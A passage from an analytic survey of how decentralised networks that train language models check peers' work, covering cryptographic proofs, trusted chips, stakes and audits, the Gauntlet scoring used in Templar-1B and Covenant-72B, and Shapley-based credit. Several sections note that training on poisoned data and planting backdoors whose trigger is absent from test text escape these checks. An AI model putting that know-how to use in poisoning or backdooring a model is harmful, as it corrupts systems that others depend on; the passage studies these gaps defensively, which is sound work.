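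Liang and colleagues avoid the computation needed to prove each training step by proving only the finished model's loss. A developer commits to the model, an auditor then chooses some test text, and the developer proves the model's loss on it. Because the commitment comes first, the developer cannot tune the model to the test. They estimate that the proof would take 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model, a figure they get by adding up separate measurements of the model's operations. The proof does not show how the model was trained. It would also add little in Templar-1B or Covenant-72B, where peers publish their updates and validators can measure the loss directly.

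### Trusted hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected area meant to keep even the machine's owner from reading or altering it. In a process called attestation, the chip then uses a built-in secret key to sign a statement of which program it ran. A network that relies on attestation has to trust the manufacturer and the chip's defences, and it has to turn away peers whose hardware lacks the feature. Gensyn notes that most graphics chips lack it.

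Gensyn also mentions weaknesses in early versions, and newer ones have had them too. The Foreshadow attack of 2018 extracted attestation keys from Intel's SGX system. In 2025, TEE.fail obtained such keys from fully updated Intel server processors with a device that taps the connection to the memory. Someone with a stolen key can sign false statements about what a machine has run. Physical attacks are especially worrying in an open network because the peer being checked usually has physical access to the machine.

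### Correct training on poisoned data

Like sampled re-runs, all these methods check whether a peer ran the prescribed program, not whether its data were clean. If the assigned text is poisoned, two honest peers return the same poisoned update, so Verde has no dispute to settle. A zero-knowledge proof of the work would still be valid, and a trusted chip would still attest to it.

Exact checking can reveal data that a peer added without declaring it, as long as someone replays the step where it was added. Open-1B's auditors can also search the published training text for anything suspicious, but they have to recognise it. Donaghy and colleagues accept that their audit doesn't remove biases from the model.

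A computation can be correct without being useful. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2026) applies the referee idea to judging which of two models is better. In its mathematical protocols, a referee with two competing helpers, one of them honest, can choose the better model while itself checking the true answer to only one question. The helpers need an exponential amount of computation in the worst case, so this is not yet a practical way to score updates.

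The costs in the table cover different jobs and hardware, so they show only rough scale.

| Method | Who or what must be trusted | Cost | Largest model shown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verde with RepOps (Arun and colleagues) | At least one peer on each job, and the referee | At least double the computing; about 3.3 times for a 1-billion-parameter model on A100s | RepOps tests: 1 billion parameters for full training, 8 billion for fine-tuning |
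| Public replay of steps (Donaghy and colleagues) | At least one honest auditor for each step | About 5 times slower training, plus the replays | 1.6 billion parameters |
| Kaizen (Abbaszadeh and colleagues) | The cryptography | About 18 minutes per step, including commitments | 10 million parameters |
| SUMMER (Li and Fan) | The cryptography | 70 seconds per step | 12 million parameters |
| zkLoRA (Liao and colleagues) | The cryptography | About 5 to 13 minutes per step on one example, including commitments | 13 billion parameters, fine-tuning only |
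| Trusted hardware (Gensyn) | The chip's maker and its defences against the owner | No figure given | No model given |

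## Deposits, fines and random audits

A network that re-runs 5% of its peers' work misses most fakes, but it can still make faking unprofitable if the penalty is high enough. Many designs therefore require a peer to post a stake before it starts work. If the network catches the peer cheating, it confiscates some or all of the stake, which is called slashing.

### How large the stake has to be

Suppose a job pays R, and a peer that fakes it saves g in computing costs. The network audits each job with probability p, and an audit exposes a fake with probability d. A peer caught cheating loses both the pay and its stake S. Faking therefore gains g for certain and loses R + S with probability p × d, so it doesn't pay when

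p × d × (R + S) ≥ g

If a job pays $10 and costs $8 to compute, faking it saves $8. If the network audits 5% of jobs and catches 90% of the fakes it audits, the chance of catching a fake, p × d, is 4.5%. To deter faking, the payment plus the stake, R + S, must be at least $8/0.045, or about $178, so the stake must be about $168. With no stake, the network would have to audit 89% of jobs.

Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Proof of Sampling*, derive a version of this condition for networks that run finished AI models:

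p > C / ((1 − r)(R + S))

C is the cost of the computation and r is the share of the network's machines that the cheat controls. The assumption is that an audit always exposes a fake unless one of the cheat's own machines carries out the audit, so 1 − r replaces d.

A network can also avoid requiring a stake by paying for many jobs at once. Suppose it pays $1,000 for every 100 jobs and withholds the whole sum if the peer fails a single audit. Faking one job then saves the peer $8 but costs it $45 on average. Faking all 100 saves $800, but the peer has a 99% chance of losing the $1,000. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves a general result of this kind for training jobs. If a peer that fails a check loses its pay for the whole job, the network needs no stake, and the number of segments it must re-run grows only with the logarithm of the job's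 length. With a fine comparable to the pay, re-running a fixed number of segments is enough, whatever the job's length.

The prospect of future earnings also deters cheating. In *MAGNET*, a design for a decentralised training network that had not yet launched publicly, Kim and Park (2026) count a cheating peer's lost future rewards as part of its penalty. These are added to a fine of 10% to 100% of its deposit. If a peer makes $2 profit per job and values each job 1% less than the one before, its future profits are worth about $198 to it, more than its $168 deposit. But the peer loses those profits only if it stays excluded, and a pseudonymous peer can return under a new key. Kim and Park's deterrence inequality also leaves out the chance of detection, which amounts to assuming that cheating is always caught.

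### What audits cost honest peers

If rounding differences make honest work fail a fraction f of its audits, an honest peer loses p × f × (R + S) per job on average. When the stake is only just large enough to deter cheating, p × (R + S) equals g/d, so the average loss is

f × g / d

If a network audits less often and raises fines to compensate, honest peers lose the same amount on average, but their losses are rarer and larger.

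*VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports error rates for a prototype that checks the output of finished models. The chosen thresholds caught 99.85% of attacks and wrongly failed 1.9% of honest runs. At that false-alarm rate, the peer in the example would lose $178 about once in 1,050 jobs, which averages 17 cents a job, or 8% of its $2 profit. An operator with a thousand machines can treat these losses as a running cost, but an operator with one machine loses the profit from 89 jobs at once. False alarms cost an honest peer more under lump-sum payment. It would have a 9% chance of losing each $1,000 payment, an average loss of $91 out of a $200 profit.

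One remedy is to fine a peer only if a second auditor also rejects the job. If the errors are independent, the false-alarm rate falls from 1.9% to 0.04%. The detection rate falls from 90% to 81%, which raises the necessary stake only to about $188. But the errors may well not be independent, since a chip that rounds unusually could fail every audit. The bit-for-bit reproducible arithmetic that Arun and colleagues built removes these rounding mismatches but slows training.

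Stakes also tie up money. A peer must not be able to withdraw its stake before the audits are finished, so Wang and colleagues impose a waiting period on withdrawals. Suppose the wait is a week, each job takes 20 minutes, and every job needs its own $168 stake. One peer would then have about $85,000 locked up. A stake shared between jobs would be smaller, but it would still have to outweigh the savings from faking many of them at once. Either way, the rule favours operators with capital over someone who has one suitable machine and little money.

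### Saboteurs and gains from outside

A saboteur expects a further gain, B, from outside the network. If the saboteur keeps it only when undetected, the condition becomes

p × d × (R + S) ≥ g + (1 − p × d) × B

With B = $10,000 and the other figures unchanged, the stake has to be about $212,000. The table shows how the required stake varies with the audit rate.

| Chance of an audit | Stake to deter a lazy peer | Stake to deter a saboteur with $10,000 to gain |
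| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | $879 | $1.1 million |
| 5% | $168 | $212,000 |
| 20% | $34 | $46,000 |
| 50% | $8 | $12,000 |

If the network merges the bad update before the audit, the saboteur may keep the gain even when caught. The required stake at a 5% audit rate then rises to about $222,000, which is more than any honest peer would lock up for a $10 job.

The network doesn't know B either. For this reason, Teutsch and Reitwießner (2017) concede in *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* that "No penalty scheme can deter all such attacks" on Truebit, their system for outsourcing computations too large for the Ethereum blockchain. Kim and Park likewise leave out attackers who ignore cost.

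Stakes therefore work best against cheats who want to be paid. A lazy peer gains only the computing costs it saves. A copier fails a re-run if the protocol assigned it different text from the peer it copied. An operator who uploads one update under ten keys fails under the same condition, and must also post ten stakes. A stake can deter a saboteur only if the possible gain is small or the stake is enormous. No stake is large enough to deter a poisoner who trains exactly as prescribed on planted pages, because d, the chance of detection, is zero.

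### The verifier's dilemma

All of this assumes that auditors do the audits. Luu, Teutsch and colleagues (2015), in *Demystifying Incentives in the Consensus Computer*, described how this assumption can fail in cryptocurrencies and called the problem the verifier's dilemma. Miners, who compete to add blocks of transactions to the ledger, are also supposed to check one another's blocks, but they earn nothing for it. Jain, Saxena and colleagues (2016), in *How to verify computation with a rational network*, explain that a miner can get ahead of the others by skipping transactions that take a long time to verify. Teutsch and Reitwießner cite the Bitcoin fork of July 2015 as a real case, which temporarily disrupted the whole network.

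In a training network, the dilemma gets worse as stakes deter more cheating. If no peer cheats, an auditor who reports "pass" without looking is always right and saves the cost of the re-run. Once auditors stop looking, cheating becomes profitable again. Zhao and colleagues prove that if auditors can report only "success" or "fail" and checking has any cost, no payment rule gives a stable outcome in which all peers and auditors are always honest.

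Paying auditors a bounty for each fake they find can reduce cheating but not eliminate it. In the running example, a full re-run costs the auditor $8. Even if the bounty is the cheat's entire $168 stake, checking pays only when more than about 5% of jobs are fake. *opML* (2024), a design for running AI models under blockchain supervision, reaches a similar result, with rational peers cheating some of the time and rational auditors checking some of the time. A larger bounty lowers the rate of cheating, but *It Takes Two* (2024) points out that no bounded reward can cover the cost of checking as the share of cheats approaches zero.

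Bounties also let a cheater recover its deposit by reporting itself under a second key. Truebit therefore pays challengers at most half of the lost deposit. A cheater who reports itself can still recover up to that half, so the deposit must be about twice as large to have the same effect.

### Planting errors for auditors to find

Truebit deals with the dilemma by making sure that there are always errors to find. In about one task in a thousand, the system orders the peer to submit a wrong answer, and an auditor who reports it wins a jackpot. It works as follows:

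1. The peer commits to a secret random number before it takes on a task.
2. It computes the answer, then publishes hashes of a correct answer and an incorrect one.
3. The secret number and the hash of the next block together determine whether this task has a forced error. At this point only the peer knows.
4. The peer puts forward one of the two answers, and auditors decide whether to challenge it.
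5. The peer reveals the secret number. If the error was forced, the challengers share the jackpot and the customer receives the correct answer.

Rewarding auditors for finding planted errors is expensive. An auditor who spends $8 on each check and finds a planted error once in a thousand tasks needs a jackpot of at least $8,000 to break even. Teutsch and Reitwießner estimate that customers would have to pay a verification tax of 500% to 5,000% of the task's cost. A training network could re-run every task several times for the same money.

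Such large jackpots also attract attacks, and Teutsch and Reitwießner call them the system's "Achilles' heel". To stop one auditor from claiming several shares under different names, Truebit halves the total payout for each extra challenger. But an attacker can then challenge one forced error a hundred times, which shrinks the jackpot to almost nothing and drives honest auditors away before the attacker submits a false result. To counter this, Truebit has auditors choose tasks at random and ignore such attacks. Planted errors would also delay training, because peers could not safely build on an update until they knew whether it was one of them.

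Zhao and colleagues plant harmless variations, called flags, instead of wrong answers. The protocol gives each segment of training a normal random seed, the number that fixes how the data are shuffled, and two alternatives. All three produce valid training. The peer secretly uses an alternative seed for some segments, 20% of them in the experiments. An auditor who re-runs a flagged segment with the normal seed gets a mismatch and has to try an alternative to identify the flag. A correct report earns a reward and a wrong guess costs more than the reward, so checking is profitable even if nobody cheats.

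Peers can also use the flags to cheat. An auditor tries only one of the two alternatives and, if it doesn't match, assumes the other. A peer can therefore declare a fake segment to be a flag and get past any one auditor half the time. Zhao and colleagues use the majority vote of five auditors, which detects such a fake with probability 1/2. If one of the five is colluding with the peer, the probability falls to 5/16, and with two it falls to 1/8. At a 5% audit rate, the stake in the running example would rise from $310 to $502 with one colluding auditor and $1,270 with two. The experiments used small image classifiers on a single consumer graphics card, so they provide little evidence about the overhead for a language model.

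### Drawing auditors at random

If auditors volunteer, a cheat can have a friend audit its work. Many designs therefore choose auditors at random after the peer has committed to its result. A cheat may then try to manipulate the source of the randomness. Truebit relies partly on the hash of the next block, and a miner who dislikes the outcome can discard the block, forfeiting the mining reward. Clément Lesaege pointed out that a cheat could set up a smart contract that pays miners to do this. The attack is worthwhile when the expected gain exceeds the block reward.

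Wang and colleagues use a verifiable random function instead. The program that assigns jobs uses a secret key to turn each request into a random-looking number and a proof, which anyone can check to detect tampering with the draw. But whoever holds the key can work out the assignments before anyone else and could pass them on to a cheat.

An auditor chosen at random may still skip the audit. VeriLLM therefore makes each auditor commit to the intermediate values of its own calculation, and only then chooses which values the auditor must reveal. An auditor who did no work cannot produce matching values unless the peer being audited has privately supplied them.

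### Auditors who collude

Random assignment makes collusion less likely but doesn't prevent it. If a cheat controls 30% of the auditors in a large pool and each audit has one auditor, detection in the running example falls from 90% to 63% and the required stake rises to about $244. Panels that decide by majority vote do better, but a panel of three drawn from the same pool would still have a dishonest majority about 22% of the time. VeriLLM lets a rejected peer appeal to a larger panel, whose majority is more likely to reflect the whole pool. Appeals work only if most auditors in the pool are honest.

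*Verifying Outsourced Computation in an Edge Computing Marketplace* (2022) uses bounties to discourage collusion between a worker and its auditor. Either one earns a bounty for exposing the other's dishonesty. If the bounties are set correctly, each earns more by reporting the other than by colluding. The method does not work when one operator controls both the worker's and the auditor's keys.

### When the token's price falls

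Networks usually hold stakes in their own token, but peers pay for electricity and chips in ordinary money. If the token loses half its value, the $168 stake is worth $84. The expected loss from cheating falls to about $4.20, well below the $8 saving, and the network would have to audit about 9.5% of jobs instead of 5% to deter cheating again. If the network also pays rewards in the token, the $10 reward falls to $5, so honest peers lose money on every job while cheats still make a profit.

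A blockchain program cannot look up exchange rates by itself, so Truebit's designers planned to update the price of computing by hand at first and look for a decentralised source later. A network can demand larger stakes to allow for price changes, but this makes it harder for small operators to join. Successful sabotage would probably also lower the token's price, so the fine would be worth less after a more damaging attack.

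### Fines in live networks

Gonka, a live network on which participants run already trained AI models, by default requires collateral for 80% of a participant's weight in governance votes. It slashes this collateral for downtime and for invalid results, but fines a participant for invalid results at most once per epoch, or accounting period. This protects honest participants from repeated fines when a machine malfunctions, but it also means a cheat pays the same fine for a thousand false results in an epoch as for one. To deter cheating, the fine therefore has to outweigh what a participant could save by faking results for a whole epoch.

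Polkadot, a general-purpose blockchain, sets lower fines for faults that are more likely to be honest mistakes. Cevallos notes in *Slashing mechanisms* that validators earn 10% to 20% a year on their stake, so losing 1% wipes out many weeks of earnings. The fine is at most 0.1% of stake for isolated faults that will eventually happen to most validators. An AI network could likewise fine a single failed audit lightly and keep heavy fines for repeated failures, but anyone who cheats only occasionally would also get light fines.

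Networks that run finished models can use small fines because checking takes little computation. In VeriLLM, by Wang and colleagues, auditors already have the full answer, so they can process it in one pass with about 1% of the computation needed to generate it. VeriLLM can therefore check every job, and its example payments are a reward of 6 and a fine of 2. Re-running a segment of training takes as much computation as the original work, so a training network has to choose between frequent audits and large stakes.

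## Scoring each update by how much it lowers the loss

Re-running a peer's work takes a lot of computation and gives the peer no reason to improve on the prescribed method. A network can avoid both problems by testing the peer's update instead, as Templar-1B and Covenant-72B did with a scoring system called Gauntlet. Lidin and colleagues, who designed Gauntlet, want peers to compete on hardware, connections and code, as long as their updates help the model.

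### The LossScore

Gauntlet's main measure is

LossScore = L(θ, D) − L(θ − β × Δ, D)

L is the loss, θ the shared model, Δ the peer's update and D a random sample of the training data. If the loss on the sample is 2.500 before the validator applies the update and 2.492 afterwards, the LossScore is 0.008. A harmful update raises the loss and gets a negative score.

The factor β sets how much of the update the validator applies. Suppose the model is a single parameter at 2.00 and a peer proposes to lower it by 0.10. With β = 0.5, the validator applies half the change and measures the loss at 1.95. Lidin and colleagues set β below the step size for the merged update because one peer's update is noisier than an average of many. When the validator's steps were too large, more updates got negative scores and the ranking of peers became inconsistent.

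Measuring a loss takes only a forward pass, which needs about a third of the computation of a training step. A validator that measures the loss before and after an update, on two samples each as big as one training batch, runs four forward passes. These take about as much computation as 1.3 training steps, whereas re-running a peer's round in Covenant-72B would take 30 steps. The validator still needs hardware that can run the whole model.

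### Why Gauntlet ranks peers

Raw LossScores don't work well when added up across rounds. Lidin and colleagues found that a peer using the same method could get very different scores in adjacent rounds. Within a round, however, the order of the scores matched the quality of the work fairly well, and peers that processed more data tended to score highest.

Suppose a validator tests peers A, B and C in one round and measures loss reductions of 0.020, 0.015 and 0.010. A few rounds later it tests B, C and D and measures 0.006, 0.004 and 0.005. C's average is 0.007 and D's is 0.005, even though D beat C in the only round in which the validator tested both. C's average is higher only because C was also tested in the earlier round, when all the scores were higher.

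Gauntlet therefore treats each round of tests as a match and keeps only the finishing order. It feeds that order into *OpenSkill* (Joshy, 2024), a free-software rating system for multiplayer games. As with chess ratings, a peer's rating rises when it finishes above others, and rises more if those peers were highly rated. The validator can then compare peers that it has never tested in the same round. Lidin and colleagues call this rating the LossRating.

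This kind of rating is purely relative, so if all the updates in a match are poor, the least bad one still wins and its sender's rating goes up.

### Comparing assigned and random data

A copied update gets the same LossScore as the original, so Gauntlet assigns each peer its own slice of the training data in every round. The validator measures the update's LossScore on both that slice and random text. If the peer trained on its slice, the score should be higher on the slice than on the random text. Choi and colleagues' memorisation test relies on the same side effect of training.

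The validator records +1 if the score is higher on the assigned slice and −1 if it is lower, and keeps a running average, μ:

new μ = γ × old μ + (1 − γ) × (+1 or −1)

The constant γ, between 0 and 1, determines how slowly old results fade. With γ = 0.9, ten results of +1 in a row raise a newcomer's μ from 0 to 0.65. A copier's update comes from someone else's slice, so its results are like coin tosses and its μ should stay near 0. If an operator trains on one slice and uploads the update under ten keys, the same applies to nine of them, because they have other slices. With γ = 0.9, the μ of a peer with coin-toss results would still often drift by chance as far as 0.2 in either direction.

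Peers can get round this test. They must train on their assigned slice but may add other data, so an operator with ten keys could train once on all ten slices and upload the same update under each key, and all ten should pass. A copier could also take another peer's update and add a few training steps on its own slice. Even a slight advantage on that slice earns a full +1, although the short upload window leaves little time for this. Lidin and colleagues report no experiments with either method. In Covenant-72B the slices could also overlap, which makes it harder to tell one peer's training from another's.

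### Deadline, format and synchronisation

The validator also runs cheaper checks on many more peers, always including those whose updates the network is currently merging. It checks that a peer has uploaded something within the permitted window, neither early nor late, and that the file has the right dimensions and number format. It then checks whether the peer is working from the current model. For this, each peer sends two values from every block of parameters, and the validator calculates

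SyncScore = (average gap between the validator's values and the peer's) / α

Dividing by the step size α turns the gap into a rough number of missed rounds. In Templar-1B, the network kept only the sign of each entry in the merged update, so every parameter moved up or down by exactly α in each round. A peer that missed one round would be off by α everywhere and get a SyncScore of 1. Gauntlet set the limit at 3. Moves in opposite directions cancel out, so a peer can be further behind than its SyncScore indicates. The check is good for finding machines that have fallen behind, but a cheat can pass it because each peer supplies its own values and can work out the right ones from the public updates without doing any training.

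If a peer fails any of these checks, the validator multiplies that peer's μ by 0.75. Five failures in a row cut μ to 24% of what it was. If μ is already negative, though, a failure raises it, because multiplying by 0.75 moves it closer to zero.

### From scores to pay

The final score combines the two running measures:

PeerScore = μ × LossRating

A peer with useful updates but no sign of training on its own slice therefore scores near zero. To set the payments, the validator subtracts the lowest PeerScore from each peer's score, squares the results and divides by their total:

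share = (PeerScore − lowest)² / (sum of the same quantity for all peers)

Suppose three peers score 4, 2 and 0 points above the minimum. The squares are 16, 4 and 0, so the peers earn 80%, 20% and nothing. Without the squaring, the first two would earn 67% and 33%. Lidin and colleagues chose the exponent of 2 so that someone with ten chips would rather run one strong peer than ten weak ones. Whether this works depends on how fast the score grows with computing power.

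Because the formula measures each peer's score from the lowest one, one very bad peer changes what the others earn. If a fourth peer joins 4 points below the previous minimum, the original three are 8, 6 and 4 points above the new minimum, and their shares become 55%, 31% and 14%.

When updates are merged, the G peers with the highest scores each get a weight of 1/G and the rest get zero. With G = 15, the sixteenth peer's update goes unused, but that peer still earns something, so it has a reason to stay and take over when one of the top 15 drops out.

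### Templar-1B

Templar-1B was the first full test of this system. It ran for 20,000 rounds on FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational web pages. The run used about 200 graphics chips, and each round lasted 84 seconds, according to Learn Bittensor's *τemplar*, a guide to the subnet. At that pace, the run would take about 19 days.

With only five loss tests per round, a peer with a good record could get bad updates merged for a while before the validator tested it. If there were 50 peers and the validator chose five at random each round, a peer would have a 12% chance of avoiding a loss test for 20 rounds, or 28 minutes. Learn Bittensor describes peers who built up high scores with good work, then switched off their machines and relied on those scores. The quick checks catch a peer that sends nothing, but one that uploads junk in the right format can go undetected until its next loss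 test.

For comparison, Lidin and colleagues trained a model with AdamW, a standard optimiser, using the equivalent of 15 peers that each processed 400,000 tokens per round. The two models did about equally well:

| Test | Templar-1B | AdamW baseline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 51.0% | 51.0% |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 71.4% | 71.9% |
| ARC-Easy (school science questions) | 59.2% | 58.9% |
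| Training text, in tokens | 100–200 billion (estimate) | 120 billion |

The models trained for the same number of rounds, but not necessarily on the same amount of data. If Templar-1B's peers processed close to 200 billion tokens, the open network used two-thirds more text than the baseline to get the same result.

Lidin and colleagues also ran a controlled simulation with three peers. One processed the default 400,000 tokens per round and another processed 800,000. The third paused early on for three rounds, then resumed from its outdated copy of the model. Their LossScores fluctuated from round to round, but the ratings soon separated them, with the peer that used more data well ahead and the outdated one falling behind. This supports using rankings rather than raw scores. None of the peers copied an update or tried to do damage, so the simulation doesn't show how Gauntlet handles dishonest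 peers.

### Covenant-72B

The Covenant-72B training run used the same scoring system at a much larger scale. It covered about 1.1 trillion tokens over roughly 6,200 rounds, which would take about three months at 21 minutes a round.

The organisers tuned the rewards to keep the number of active peers always slightly above the 20 places in each merge, but participation was lower than planned for part of the run. The step size in each peer's local training was supposed to shrink steadily on a schedule tied to the total amount of text. With fewer peers, the network needed more rounds to get through the text, so the organisers held the step size constant for 13,500 steps in the middle of the run.

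On average, peers submitted 24.4 updates in each round, and the network left out 7.5 of them. The limit of 20 explains some of the omissions, but about three of the 20 places were empty on average, so in many rounds the validator probably rejected updates that it had room for.

Lidin and colleagues compared the model with Meta's LLaMA-2-70B from 2023 and the LLM360 project's open-source model K2, both of which were trained in data centres. MMLU consists of exam questions from many subjects, and WinoGrande tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to.

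| Test | Covenant-72B | K2 (65B) | LLaMA-2-70B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-Challenge | 56.8% | 53.8% | 57.4% |
| ARC-Easy | 80.9% | 76.0% | 79.6% |
| PIQA | 81.6% | 82.5% | 82.6% |
| OpenBookQA | 44.0% | 48.0% | 49.4% |
| HellaSwag | 80.6% | 82.9% | 84.3% |
| WinoGrande | 75.9% | 76.4% | 80.4% |
| MMLU | 67.1% | 65.5% | 65.6% |
| Training text, in tokens | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion |

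Covenant-72B is close to both models on most tests and was trained on less text than either. It was behind both on MMLU until the last 1% or so of training, when the organisers switched from ordinary web text to a selected mixture that included instructions, code and mathematics. The switch raised its MMLU score from 62.5% to 67.1%, which put it in the lead, and changed its other scores by less than a percentage point.

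Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fully controlled, because the models differ in their data and training methods as well as in who trained them. Measuring the effect of openness would require training the same model on the same text in a data centre, which nobody has done at 72 billion parameters.

### No controlled attack

Covenant-72B shows that a large model can converge with open participation, which was far from obvious beforehand. It is much weaker evidence that Gauntlet can withstand attackers. Lidin and colleagues did not plant hostile peers and count how many of those peers' updates Gauntlet accepted. They describe the rejected updates as low in quality or apparently in bad faith, for instance because of suspected copying, but do not say how many were hostile. The run may therefore have gone well because the defences were strong or because hardly anyone attacked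 it.

The subnet has had at least one serious attack. According to Learn Bittensor, someone discovered one Christmas Day that updates containing very large numbers could disrupt the whole subnet, and the developers spent 48 hours fixing the problem. Lidin and colleagues expect badly scaled updates to get poor LossScores. But in the algorithm they published for Templar-1B, the validator calculates the LossScore using only the sign of each entry in an update, so multiplying an update by a thousand doesn't change its score. Protection against oversized updates therefore has to come from the separate step that rescales updates before merging.

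The LossScore also can't detect a backdoor whose trigger is missing from the test text.

### One validator and one storage provider

Several validators can score the peers, and Bittensor combines their scores to set the payments. In Templar-1B, however, the validator with the most stake alone chose which updates to merge, so it could have left out a competitor's work or favoured its own. Other participants can download the same uploads and run their own tests, but Lidin and colleagues describe no way for them to overrule that validator's choices. They say later versions could decentralise the selection.

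The leading validator can also fail by accident. Covenant AI's *Checkpoint-One*, a progress report from early in the Covenant-72B run, describes instability caused partly by the validator running out of memory. Because peers get their checkpoints from that validator, its failures left some peers out of sync with the shared model. The developers changed the software to handle these cases.

Every update in Covenant-72B also passed through storage run by one company, Cloudflare. This meant that peers didn't have to accept direct connections from strangers, and each upload got a reliable timestamp. But an outage at Cloudflare would stop all peers from exchanging updates. Lidin and colleagues accept that the system can be only as reliable as its cloud provider.

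### Training for the score

Peers have strong reasons to find out what raises their scores. Learn Bittensor warns that anyone who runs the default software unmodified will lose their place on the subnet. Some of the changes peers make are real improvements, such as faster code that processes more text. Covenant AI says it can usually detect when peers get faster and then shortens the time allowed for each round. A peer with faster code loses its advantage once the others catch up, but the network remains faster.

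Such changes also mean that Covenant-72B's count of 1.1 trillion tokens is an estimate. The organisers multiplied the number of active peers by the standard workload and corrected for failed uploads.

Other changes might raise the score without helping the final model. The LossScore measures how much an update lowers the loss immediately, and Lidin and colleagues count it as a success if peers tune their settings to increase that drop. But the best update for the next round isn't always the best for the whole run. For example, reducing the step size often lowers the loss quickly because the parameters stop overshooting, but reducing it too early slows later learning. Short-sighted tuning could explain why Templar-1B's early lead over the baseline did not lead to a better final model. Differences between the two optimisers could also explain it, and no published experiment separates the two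 explanations.

Covenant AI's old subnet now applies loss testing to whole models. TAO Daily's *Teutonic SN3 is cooking a 24B looped transformer* reports that a developer known as Const rebuilt the subnet as Teutonic four days after the company left. Each peer now trains its own version of the current best model, and the version with the lowest loss on 10,000 samples becomes the new "king". The subnet no longer has to merge updates from strangers, but it discards the work of every losing peer.

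Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* gives the results of a 70-day contest that ended in August 2026. Of 2,163 challengers, 203 became king, each by showing a statistically robust reduction in loss. The best model was king number 191, so about a dozen later kings won their duels without surpassing it. This suggests that even careful loss tests can reward changes that don't last.

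## Dividing credit for a jointly trained model

Teutonic keeps one winner and discards the rest, so it doesn't have to account for how its peers' work fits together. But when a network merges updates, two that each score well alone may duplicate each other. To pay peers for what they add, the network has to measure marginal contribution, the difference one participant's work makes to the joint result.

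### Three measures

Suppose peers A and B submit duplicate work worth 6 points of improvement, and C submits different work worth 4. All three together are worth 10, because the second copy of the duplicate adds nothing. There are three common ways to value each peer's work:

- **Value alone:** how much the model improves with only this peer's update. The LossScore is a measure of this kind.
- **Leave-one-out value:** how much worse the joint result gets without this peer's update.
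- **Shapley value:** the peers join one at a time, and each gets credit for the improvement at the moment it joins. A peer's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders of joining. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for games in which players cooperate.

| Measure | A | B | C | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alone | 6 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| Left out | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Shapley | 3 | 3 | 4 | 10 |

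The peers' individual values add up to more than the peers achieved together. Under leave-one-out, A and B get nothing because each makes the other redundant, although the network would lose 6 points if both left. Under the Shapley value, A gets 3, the average of the 6 points it adds in the half of the orders where it joins before B and the 0 it adds in the other half. C adds 4 whenever it joins.

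The general formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of peers, |S| is the number of peers in a group S, and v(S) is the value of the result that S produces. The sum runs over every group S that doesn't include peer i. The last bracket is what peer i adds to that group, and the fraction weights this contribution by the share of joining orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. (3! means 3 × 2 × 1, and 0! is 1.) A adds 6 to the empty group (weight 1/3) and 6 to the group containing only C (weight 1/6). It adds nothing to a group that includes B, so its value is 2 + 1 = 3.

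The Shapley value is the only rule that meets four conditions:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the total.
- Symmetry: two peers who add the same amount to every group get the same share.
- Null player: a peer who adds nothing to any group gets nothing.
- Linearity: if the overall score is the sum of two tests, a peer's share is the sum of its shares on each test.

*What is your data worth?* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2019) applied the Shapley value to training data and derived it from symmetry, the null-player condition and linearity alone. This is a slip, because leave-one-out also meets those three conditions and only efficiency rules it out.

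### Inventing participants

If A registers a second key and uploads the same work under it, three keys hold the duplicate and each gets 2. A's operator now collects 4 instead of 3, B drops from 3 to 2, and C still gets 4, although the model hasn't changed. This happens because symmetry requires equal pay for equal work under every key, and the formula doesn't account for who owns the keys. A rule that divides credit fairly among participants may therefore be unfair when one participant can register as several.

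In *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* (2020), Han, Wooldridge and colleagues proved that registering copies never lowers an operator's total Shapley payment. The proof assumes diminishing returns (a peer adds less to a larger group) and copies that add nothing to a group that already has the original. As the number of copies grows, the payment rises towards what the operator's work would be worth alone, and the first copy brings the largest gain.

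They also studied the Banzhaf value, which averages what a peer adds to each possible group of the other peers, giving every group the same weight. The table shows what A's operator would collect in the example as it adds keys while B and C keep one each.

| A's keys | Alone | Left out | Shapley | Banzhaf |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 12 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 18 | 0 | 4.5 | 2.25 |
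| 10 | 60 | 0 | 5.45 | 0.06 |

Under the Banzhaf value, A's operator gains nothing from a second key and loses money by adding more. Disguising the copies with a little noise hardly helps, since Han and colleagues show that the extra gain is no larger than the small amount of new value the noisy copies add.

But Banzhaf values don't have to add up to the total. With two keys for A, the payments in the example add up to 8.5, not 10. A network that pays out a fixed amount each period would have to scale them up, and A's operator would then get 3/8.5, or 35%, compared with 30% when it had one key. To keep the protection, the network would have to leave the difference unpaid.

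The Banzhaf value also doesn't deal with someone who copies another peer's work. If only A and C take part, A earns 6. If a stranger then uploads a copy of A's update, both the Banzhaf and the Shapley value give A and the stranger 3 each. Leave-one-out gives both of them nothing, so a rival could wipe out A's pay by uploading a copy.

*Faithful Group Shapley Value* (2025) solves part of the problem for data. It deals with a "shell company" attack, in which a company divides its data among several fronts to increase its share. Under the paper's rule, a group's value does not change when other participants regroup themselves. There is still no general solution to the copying of other groups' data. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (2026) points out that existing methods assume the set of data items is fixed before valuation begins, but a cheat with many keys can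 change that set.

Some attacks need no extra keys. *Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation in Federated Learning* (2025) describes an attack in which participants who train a model together, while keeping their data private, make their own data look more valuable than it is. The Shapley, Banzhaf and leave-one-out values are all vulnerable to this attack.

### The cost of an exact answer

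Exact Shapley values require testing every possible group of peers. Covenant-72B merged at most 20 peers in a round, and 20 peers form 2²⁰ groups, or about a million. If merging and testing one group took a second, scoring a round of that size would take 12 days. Leave-one-out would need only 21 tests.

Those figures apply to one round, where the updates already exist. Valuing a peer's work over a whole run takes far more computation, because each update depends on the model that earlier updates produced. The network would have to retrain from the start for each group.

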